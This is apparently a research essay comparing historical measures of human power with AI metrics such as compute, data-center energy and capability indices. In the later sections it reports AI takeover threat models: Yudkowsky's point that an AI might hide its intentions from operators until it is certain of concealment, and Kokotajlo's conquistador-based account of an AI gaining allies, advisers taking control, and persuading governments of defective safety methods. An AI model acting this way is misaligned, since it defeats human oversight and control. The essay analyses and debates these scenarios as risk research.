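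Hanson's plain sum of four terms missed the data by an average of 1.8 percent, while the best accelerating curve missed by 10 percent. That comparison favors Hanson less than it seems, because his sum has eight adjustable numbers and an accelerating curve has only two or three. Recent growth has also been slower than his preferred version implies. When the farming and industrial terms are equal, output should grow at the average of their two rates and double in 12 to 13 years. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

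Roodman's own model returns to continuous acceleration but lets the data determine how strong it is:

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*ᴮ + *d* + random shocks

The constant *s* sets the general speed, and *d* covers steady gains or losses that don't depend on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if *B* is 0, while if *B* is 1 the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as it does with population in Kremer's equation. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. Any value above 0 leads to infinite output at a finite date, and the median date in his simulations is 2047.

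Roodman interprets the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could become much faster or turn into a collapse. He doesn't believe that output can become infinite.

The random shocks matter because a plague or an early invention changes all later growth. When Roodman ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE many times, one run took off before 3000 BCE and others had not taken off by 5000 CE. The actual series mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs. The starting date of the data also matters. The fitted model gives a 98 percent chance that growth never takes off when the data go back to 1 million BCE, but makes takeoff practically certain when they start in 10,000 BCE.

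### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. Everyone in this debate agrees that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution, but not on whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years, as Kremer's theory requires. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, the exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 0, the value for no acceleration.

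Whether population growth appears to accelerate before 1700 can depend on the estimate for a single year, 1 CE. In the estimates Kremer used, the population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE and 610 million in 1700. It doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 920 years in the second, which looks like clear acceleration. But published estimates for 1 CE range from 170 to 400 million. If the population was 300 million, the doubling times would be about 1,600 and 1,660 years, and the acceleration would disappear.

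Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of this in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. He agreed that an error of 1.5-fold or more in the figure for 1 CE would remove the evidence for acceleration between the first farmers and 1500. But he thought losing this evidence should make people more uncertain in general, not persuade them that growth came in jumps. A model with three growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also pointed out that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that three constant rates fit this period badly.

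Garfinkel replied that a single transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration while it was under way. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, raised populations elsewhere during the same centuries, which could hide the underlying pattern. He also considers farming and industrial societies too different for one equation to describe both, because industrial societies have fossil fuels, widespread schooling, modern finance and organized research. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because the causes would all have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel answered that they could have triggered one another. In the historian Robert Allen's account, for example, growing trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then sustained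 further growth.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on whether *B* equals 1, although any value above 0 means acceleration. He also wanted critics to state exactly how random errors enter their models, because otherwise nobody can tell how badly a model fits. His own estimate stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 when he raised or lowered the early figures together. This suggests that errors all in the same direction matter little, but it doesn't address an error in a single year such as 1 CE, which can create or remove acceleration by itself.

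The best evidence for a jump comes from Roodman's checks, in which he fitted the model to data up to one date and predicted the value at the next. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Kremer's tests are less clear. His full series showed no significant break in 1800, but one appeared when he left out the years after 1960.

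Fairly good evidence supports a sudden change in the nineteenth century, but nobody knows whether growth accelerated between the spread of farming and about 1500. Morris's energy figures look more like jumps than steady acceleration. The leading Western region captured less energy per person in 1500 than in 1 CE. Its capture then grew at a rate that would double it in roughly 600 years until 1800, and in roughly 77 years after that. But Morris's Roman figure is probably too high, and the apparent stall between 1 CE and 1500 depends on it.

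### Which measures lead and which lag

Population had completed half of its doublings by around 400 BCE, energy capture per person in the leading Western region by the 1730s, and Western war-making capacity, counted from 3000 BCE, by around 1850. The energy date is sensitive to small errors, because Morris's Roman figure was within 10 percent of the halfway value. The order of the three dates is more reliable.

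Human effects on other species don't follow this order. Most extinctions of large land animals came before farming, and so before almost all the growth in the table. At sea, populations shrank before many species went extinct. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that the total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, while only about 2 percent of their species have gone extinct. Counting only extinct species would therefore miss most of the change.

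HANPP has grown more slowly than nearly every other measure since 1910, because farmers raised yields and fossil fuels replaced firewood. It has also become a poor measure of differences between regions. By 2005, according to Krausmann and colleagues, it was between 16 and 23 percent of potential plant growth in every major region except Asia, where it was higher. Energy use per person was about nine times higher in North America than in Africa at around the same time.

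### Whether the agreement is independent

Population, total energy use, gross world product and human biomass all grew several hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1800. Before 1800, the last three are essentially the population estimate multiplied by an amount per person that hardly changes (5,000 to 10,000 kcal, $400 to $700, or 50 kilograms), so the four measures don't independently confirm one another. If only 1 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, all four growth factors would be about four times larger.

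The growth models rely on the same population estimates. Kremer and Roodman both took their populations since 10,000 BCE largely from McEvedy and Jones, and Hanson used De Long's series, which took the same populations from Kremer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also found in De Long's series that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, but De Long's method of inferring early incomes helped produce that pattern. Kremer repeated his test with three other population series and got the same result, but Roodman cautions that such series are not independent.

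Morris's index adds little to his energy series for early dates because energy makes up all or most of the score. City sizes come from different evidence but measure only the leading regions.

Agreement among the measures is much stronger evidence for the period since about 1850. Censuses, fuel statistics, harvest records and whale counts come from different people who made different mistakes, and they all show rapid change. The size of the change also differs between measures in ways that shared data could not produce. For example, economic output grew far more than HANPP between 1910 and 2005.

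## Which measure each argument about AI dominance needs

People who cite the growth of human power as a precedent for AI seldom say which measure they have in mind. Their historical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains changed little during the Holocene.
2. Human power grew enormously during the same period.
3. So large gains in power do not require any gain in inborn intelligence.

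The human brain may still have been necessary for the growth even though it hardly changed, just as oxygen is necessary for a fire that spreads because the wind has risen. Chimpanzees lived through the same 11,700 years and built nothing comparable.

The conclusion can also support opposite views of AI. If people became powerful by accumulating knowledge and tools, AI systems no more intelligent than people might do the same, perhaps much faster. But a very intelligent AI might have little power at first, because it would need tools, materials and allies. The Holocene is poor evidence of how much power extra intelligence brings, since no large change in inborn intelligence is known from that period.

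### Brains and genes during the Holocene

Most of the evidence about brains concerns their size and suggests that they shrank. In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva and colleagues compared skulls from before and after the start of the Holocene. The 136 older skulls, up to 300,000 years old, had an average brain volume of 1,458 cubic centimeters. The average for recent people was 1,304, or 11 percent less. With a larger set of 5,288 recent skulls from 122 populations, the average is 1,349 and the drop is 7 percent. The researchers think most of the shrinkage happened between about 5,000 and 3,000 years ago.

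Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, had found no drop in brain size in an earlier version of the same data. More than half of its 987 skulls dated from the last century, and only 23 were between 1,000 and 5,000 years old. They therefore averaged brain size within each century, so that a century with hundreds of skulls counted no more than a century with one. The averages showed no trend over the last 30,000 years or the last 300,000. They also pointed out that farming and complex societies arose at different times in different places, so if these changes made brains shrink, the date of the drop should also vary by place. The data were too sparse to test this.

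DeSilva and colleagues replied that averaging by century gives one unusual skull as much influence as hundreds of others. They make a convincing case that brains did shrink. With 136 skulls, chance would typically shift the older average by only about 12 cubic centimeters, so the drop is far too large to be a sampling accident unless the surviving skulls are unrepresentative. Maciej Henneberg also found a drop of 100 to 150 cubic centimeters in about 14,000 skulls. The date of the drop is much less certain, because few skulls come from the period when it supposedly happened.

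People's bodies also became smaller during the Holocene, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that brains shrank more than the decrease in body size would explain. A computer model of brain evolution in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) produces a smaller drop of about 20 grams, starting about 180,000 years ago. Each step in the model represents 11,500 years, almost the whole Holocene, so it can't show changes within that period.

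Smaller brains were not necessarily less capable. DeSilva and colleagues calculate that Albert Einstein's brain had a volume of about 1,291 cubic centimeters, slightly below the modern average. They suggest that brains could shrink because people in large societies relied on one another's knowledge, and compare this to changes in the brains of social ants. That explanation is speculative, but *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* makes the simpler point that technology improved in the Holocene while brains got smaller. If brains did shrink, the first premise is false as worded, but the conclusion is better supported than if they had stayed the same size.

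Genes may have changed in ways that skulls don't show. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analyzed DNA from 15,836 people from that region. They found that natural selection had changed the frequency of hundreds of genetic variants over the past 10,000 years. According to *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), the abstract also reports that combinations of variants that predict cognitive test performance today became more common. If these variants had the same effects in the past, inborn abilities may have risen somewhat, which would make the first premise partly wrong.

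The effects may not have been the same. The predictions are based on living people, most of whom went to school and are used to tests. A variant could improve their scores by protecting their health in childhood, for example, but may have affected a Bronze Age farmer differently. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* notes that researchers don't yet know what made each gene advantageous in prehistoric times. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* objects to people who cite such results as support for race science. The ancient-DNA study also covers only one part of the world, although farming, cities and states arose independently in China and the Americas too.

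Even a real genetic change could explain little of the recent growth in power. Most measures have grown fastest since 1800, and the nine or so generations since then are too few for selection to have changed brains much. The premise that brains have barely changed is therefore safest for the last two centuries and less certain for the Holocene as a whole.

### Which kinds of power grew enormously

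The second premise is true for total energy use but false for the inhabited share of the land, which has barely grown. Energy use grew mostly because there were more people, and much less because each person used more. Growth in numbers is arguably the part of this history that AI systems could repeat most easily, since software is far easier to copy than people.

Human power over other species also grew greatly during the Holocene, measured by the share of mammal biomass that belongs to humans and their livestock. But people probably caused most of the extinctions of very large animals, many before the Holocene began. To cover that earlier growth in power, the first premise would have to be that brains changed little over the last 50,000 years or more. DeSilva and colleagues found no trend in brain size before the Holocene, so the premise may also hold over this longer period, though few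 skulls from that time survive.

### Humans and other animals

Some people fear that AI systems will gain the kind of power over humans that humans now have over other animals. A measure suited to this comparison must show who decides whether others live, breed and keep their land. A chimpanzee today can do everything its ancestors could do in 10,000 BCE, so its power to act has hardly changed. But people now largely decide whether its forest survives. Humans could similarly grow richer and use more energy than ever while losing control of their future, and neither energy capture nor economic output would reveal the loss.

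Extinctions and shares of biomass are more suitable, but they measure the results of control, which often appear long after one side has gained it. A species may be under another's control for centuries before its numbers fall, so these measures would give little warning.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the comparison with chimpanzees to argue that there might be little warning in any case. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange about how suddenly AI will transform the world, he says that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 percent of the environmental impact. An AI slightly less advanced than a dominant one might likewise have very little impact. Power can also depend on passing a threshold, since an AI that can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it is certain of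 hiding everything.

Christiano objects that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technological ability. Skill at science or at passing on culture did very little to help them survive and reproduce, so selection left these abilities undeveloped, and a small change could greatly improve them. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that evolution made humans far more general than chimpanzees by adding fairly few genes. Designs that bring such a jump therefore exist, and AI developers could come across one too.

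In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examines both steps of Christiano's argument. Ngo gives even odds that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. But culture may not have been very useful to them until their other abilities improved. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill reaches about 10 learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it reaches about 20. A slight improvement in memory or attention could therefore suddenly make culture much more useful, even if evolution had been selecting for it all along.

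Ngo assigns only a 30 percent probability to the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. One reason for doubt is that much of the field dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after an influential book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version. A neglected idea might also have a larger effect if someone discovers it when much more computing power is available. Ngo considers Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing".

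Other critics say Yudkowsky overstates the importance of brains. They draw on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that individual humans without their inherited stock of knowledge are not much more intelligent than other apes. He thinks useful knowledge such as cooking and toolmaking favored people with larger brains who learned well from others, and these people then added to that knowledge. Most species never enter this loop, because large brains are a net advantage only if there is already plenty to learn. Henrich thinks our ancestors got past this obstacle partly by living on the ground, where they had free hands, larger groups and more chances to watch one another, but he calls this part speculative.

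On this view, the decisive change was from accumulating almost no culture to accumulating some, and that change can't happen again. An AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would contribute to the human economy, as a brilliant scientist does, instead of building a civilization of its own.

This reply fits the Holocene well, because people with much the same brains had very different amounts of power at different times. But it assumes that AI systems would add their discoveries to knowledge that people can also use. If AI systems shared what they learned with one another faster than people could follow, they would in effect have their own culture. Henrich's account would then be a reason to expect another jump.

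The psychologist Geoffrey Miller defends the role of the brain and warns against treating cumulative culture as the main difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as heavy as those of chimpanzees, and in the roughly 6 million years since the two lineages separated, humans evolved language, teaching, art, music and much else. The critic he was answering agreed that these adaptations mattered, but thought they mattered because they made cumulative culture possible. The two positions can be reconciled, since brains may explain why humans and not chimpanzees built cities, while accumulated knowledge explains why humans built them only in the last several thousand years.

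Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that evolution is the wrong guide to how suddenly AI will improve. Animals learn much during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, 120,000 updates' worth survives, compared with a single round of genetic selection. Human abilities took off when culture began to preserve some of this learning. AI developers don't lose nearly as much of what their systems learn, so they can't get a comparable jump by preserving it.

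Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own training data. The objection is a good reason not to use human evolution to predict a sudden jump, but a gradual change could still leave people in the position of chimpanzees.

### Small forces and large empires

Groups with AI might come to dominate others, as industrial states dominated agrarian ones. The suitable measure for this argument is relative advantage, meaning how one side's weapons, organization, knowledge and allies compare with its opponent's at the time. The advantage need not look large in energy terms, as the occupation of Beijing in 1900 shows.

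In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses past conquests to argue that even a modest advantage can be enough for an AI to take over. He was answering people who thought an AI would first have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
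|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1519–21 | 1532–72, completed by others | 1506–13 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | Aztec empire of several million people | Inca empire, which was much larger | Port cities and several empires |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some Inca generals and a puppet ruler | Local forces in many battles |
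| Disease and civil war | Smallpox during the war | Both before the Spanish arrived | Neither was important |
| Result | Fall of the Aztec capital | Spanish control of the Inca empire | Control of strategic ports |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. The Spanish governor then sent a force twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him, because the expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated it and took in the survivors. After the people of Tenochtitlán drove him out in 1520, he joined the city of Tlaxcala in a general uprising against the Aztecs. When he attacked the capital in 1521, about 1,000 of his soldiers were Spanish, roughly 1 percent of his army.

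Pizarro also captured an emperor, by ambushing him at a meeting, and gave orders through him. Afonso's opponents, by contrast, had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. The Portuguese had better ships and perhaps better armor and cannons, but they wanted to control trade through the ports and didn't try to conquer whole empires.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary but not enough. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had far more experience of this kind of conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for about a century.

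In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. If every victory increased an army by half, an army of 500 would grow to about 97,000 after 13 victories. If the army lost more soldiers than it gained with each victory, it would eventually run out, even if it started much larger. An army's net gain from each victory can therefore matter more than its initial size.

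Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need revolutionary weapons to take over. Better software for drones, missile defense, hacking, intelligence and persuasion might be enough. The conflict might begin between two groups of people, one of them with AI advisers, and end with the advisers in control. Rivalry between AI systems would not necessarily protect humans, since the conquerors succeeded even while fighting one another.

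Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, objected that disease was the main cause of European conquest in the Americas. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. By one estimate, smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Unlike people in the Americas, Africans had immunity to Old World diseases.

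Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had captured the emperor. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. Even if disease had made the American empires 90 percent weaker, a small force would still have defeated opponents about 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society which loses 90 percent of its people loses more than 90 percent of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo at first limited the conclusion to times of chaos, but dropped this limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

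Disease can't explain how Cortés took control of the emperor, but it may well have helped him win the final battle. It probably mattered more in Peru, where it arrived before the invasion. Afonso succeeded without it, but he took ports rather than an empire. So none of the three cases shows a small force conquering a large empire without help from disease.

The British East India Company's conquest of Bengal comes closer. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive defeated a much larger army after persuading one of its commanders to change sides, and the company later gained the right to tax Bengal. The conquest fits Kokotajlo's account of allies well, though by then Europeans had been improving their military technology for two more centuries.

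Because the Spanish had local allies, one can also question whether a small force conquered Mexico at all. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk point out that rival native peoples were looking for allies against one another, and that the Spanish left most local rulers and tribute systems in place for years. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, they used the Spanish to defeat an old enemy. But the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and came to dominate them too. Kokotajlo admits to having no full explanation of why the Spanish ended up in control rather than a local ruler, but suggests that disease may have weakened the allies by then.

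The size of the Spanish advantage is also unclear. Kokotajlo notes that Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and that many soldiers exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was almost as good. Other commenters emphasize that small groups of horsemen routed thousands of people who had never faced cavalry. One cites a military historian who puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of the Old World. If that is right, the American conquests show what a very small group can do with a large advantage in weapons, and only Afonso's campaigns support the claim that a modest advantage is enough.

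A measure of total resources would have predicted the wrong winner in all three cases, as it often would have in wars between the steppe nomads and China. The Aztec empire used thousands of times more energy than Cortés's 500 men. A measure of relative advantage would have to include the people each side could recruit, which is hard to know before a war begins.

### Another agricultural or industrial revolution

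AI might also speed up economic growth, as farming and industry did. Testing that claim requires measuring the growth rate of total output, rather than biomass or the balance of military power. The economist Robin Hanson has long defended a gradual version of the claim. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued in 2008 that AI would develop step by step over decades or centuries, with each invention making others possible.

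Christiano also expects AI's effects to appear in economic growth before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, but on a much shorter timescale. He defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. If growth started at 3 percent a year, the doubling time would fall from about 23 years to less than three.

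Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that these definitions measure the wrong thing. Kokotajlo says the most important moment for AI risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time, so one could come years before the other.

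Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first. The skills needed to win at politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to transform the whole economy. The first very capable AI may also be expensive. At a million dollars a day, it would cost as much as 7,300 workers on $50,000 a year, so it would replace few workers, but a political faction might gladly pay for its advice. Faster growth also requires new products, factories and machines, which can take years to build. Seizing power can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

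An AI might not need to take over to cause a point of no return. It could persuade governments that a defective safety method works, which many respected people might already believe. People could also cause one with weaker AI systems, for instance if propaganda degraded public debate until nobody could agree on safety rules. Rival states might keep their best AI secret, so that it added little to world output. Kokotajlo doesn't consider any of this conclusive and accepts that growth could accelerate before a point of no return.

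Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower if the period before the point of no return has more of five features:

- Smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn.
- The important AI systems differ from one another and are not copies of a single model.
- Many people are worried about the risks.
- Many projects share the lead in AI.
- New technology has already made the world strange and unpredictable.

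Output growth could give the opposite answer. Suppose useful AI systems exist for years and alarm everyone, but companies take a long time to put them to work. Output growth might then jump from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without passing through 30 percent. The takeoff would be slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by Christiano's. It would be fast by Kokotajlo's and slow by Christiano's if a government suddenly built an AI that was clever enough to neutralize its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly.

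Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. By then, other peoples could have done little to reverse this. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and its growth didn't clearly speed up until around 1850. Someone watching only world output would have noticed the change long after much of the conquest was over.

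In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, someone, apparently Christiano, replies that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700 and supports this with population figures.

| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14 percent | 0.39 percent | 0.76 percent |
| Spain | 0.11 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.28 percent |
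| World | 0.09 percent | 0.18 percent | 0.41 percent |

Even 0.14 percent a year was fast for such a long period. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, but the usual estimates imply closer to 50. Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown faster than this in some earlier centuries, and that the conquests were already well advanced before the change became obvious. Kokotajlo still conceded that the Industrial Revolution supports the argument less than it had first seemed to.

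Britain's population growth was unusual well before the world's was, so a measure that followed the leading region would have given an earlier warning than a world measure. It might still have identified the wrong country, because Spain's population grew more slowly than the world's between 1500 and 1700, when Spain ruled much of the Americas. Population is only a rough guide to output, but this evidence suggests that a country could conquer others without growing rapidly.

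Yudkowsky is even more skeptical of output as a warning sign. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend until the world ends abruptly, partly because regulations will keep AI from transforming industries until it is powerful enough to get around them. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* similarly argues that governments might block AI that could otherwise have large effects on housing and medicine. Christiano remains unconvinced, according to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay. AI products may have much shorter development cycles than earlier ones, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy before much better versions exist.

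The disagreement depends mostly on how quickly AI spreads through the economy compared with how quickly it gains political or military influence, and sixteenth-century conquests can't settle that. Kokotajlo's objection counts against using output growth to judge whether people are still in control, but not against using it to test Hanson and Christiano's claim that AI speeds up the economy. Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a significantly better indicator than world output, though still not a great one. Investors can respond to what they expect AI to do before it does it.

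## Applying the measures to AI systems

Each historical measure has a rough counterpart for AI systems, but most of these measure what people have built for AI or use it for, and very few measure what AI systems control. The table gives recent figures. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. An agent is an AI system that can use software tools, for example to run code or send messages.

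| Historical measure | AI counterpart | Recent figure | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | Power capacity of the largest data center | 1,037 megawatts | People supply and direct the energy |
| Energy capture | Electricity use of all data centers | 1.5 percent of the world total (2024) | Includes ordinary computing |
| Population, biomass | Computing power of all AI chips | More than 15 million H100-equivalents (January 2026) | Chips are not individuals |
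| Population, biomass | Agents that two years of new chips could run | Tens of millions to nearly 2 billion | Depends on the model and its speed |
| Human share of plant growth | Big cloud companies' share of world investment | About 2.5 percent (2026 plans) | People make the investments |
| Human share of plant growth | Math preprints that acknowledge AI use | 25 percent (August 2026) | Counts small and large uses alike |
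| Social development index | Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 points | No natural zero |
| Destructive capacity | Cost of breaking into a web browser | About $1,000 | Covers one kind of harm |

### Energy

In November, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee second, with 946. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could easily be wrong. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

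In 10,000 BCE the whole human species, then all foragers, used about 1.1 gigawatts. The New Carlisle data center can draw nearly as much, but it depends on people for its electricity, repairs and instructions, whereas the foragers supported themselves.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, and projects about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures include email, video and other ordinary computing. For AI alone, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January. At full power all year, they would use about 90 terawatt-hours, or 0.3 percent of world electricity. If the 10 gigawatts cover only the chips, the share would be about 0.6 percent, because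 a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). Either way, AI used well under 1 percent of the energy humans use.

### Chips and copies

Chips are the closest thing AI systems have to bodies, but their weight isn't a useful measure, so Epoch AI counts their computing power. A Google TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million, and it must now be well above that. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The slower rate is still a doubling about every nine months, whereas the human population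 has never doubled in less than about 35 years.

The number of agents these chips can run has grown even faster. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates from projected shipments of AI chip memory that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion.

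The range is so wide partly because agents can use different amounts of computing capacity. A group of chips that can produce a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second could run 50,000 agents at 20 tokens per second each, or 10,000 agents at 100. Agents that read more also use more capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* therefore models several kinds of request, in which the system reads between 8 and 128 tokens for every token it writes.

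The number of agents also depends on the hardware. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt. Forkast reports 91,507 for one of Nvidia's recent systems at 20 tokens per second, about 20 times as many as Nvidia's older H200. A site with New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts could run about 95 million such agents on the newer chips but fewer than 5 million on the older ones.

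It is also unclear whether copies of one model are separate individuals. A thousand copies have the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes, so they may be more like one worker doing a thousand jobs than a thousand workers who can catch one another's mistakes. An operator can also start them all in the morning and stop them at noon. Counting people works because each person has one body, lives for years and can't merge with anyone else. For AI systems, counting completed work makes more sense.

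### Shares of investment and work

AI's share of investment is the closest financial equivalent to the human share of plant growth. Quartz (2026) reports that the four largest cloud companies invested $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. By October 2026, according to Fortune, they planned to invest up to $740 billion that year. The world invests very roughly $30 trillion a year in buildings, equipment and other assets, so these companies' share would rise from about 1.4 percent in 2025 to 2.5 percent in 2026. Some of their spending is unrelated to AI, and other companies invest in AI too.

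People who harvest a field leave less for everyone else, but an AI system can do work without leaving less, because the total amount of work can grow. People may also receive all the benefit. A rising share of work done by AI shows that people rely more on it, and that reliance could later become a source of power.

Nobody has a good figure for AI's share of all work, but there are figures for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a survey in which 25 percent of math preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17 percent of preprints acknowledged using language models. An acknowledgment of AI use counts the same whether the author used AI to correct the grammar or to find the proof, and some authors who used AI may not mention it.

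AI research is a more important case, because AI systems that improve their successors could gain abilities quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50 percent, because faster researchers would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more computing power for experiments.

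Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵, where *L* is research labor by people and AI and *C* is computing power for research. Doubling the labor alone speeds up progress 1.46-fold, and doubling both speeds it up twofold. As with the growth in total energy use, nobody can split the combined gain cleanly between its two causes. If people bought more chips because AI was helping, one can reasonably also credit AI with some of the chips' effect. Tadepalli's figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if governments limited computing power.

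### Capability and destructive capacity

The nearest counterpart to Morris's index is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 174 doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 16 percent more capable than GPT-5. Like Seshat's measure of social complexity, the index therefore has no growth factor. It also measures performance on tests, not what AI systems achieve outside them.

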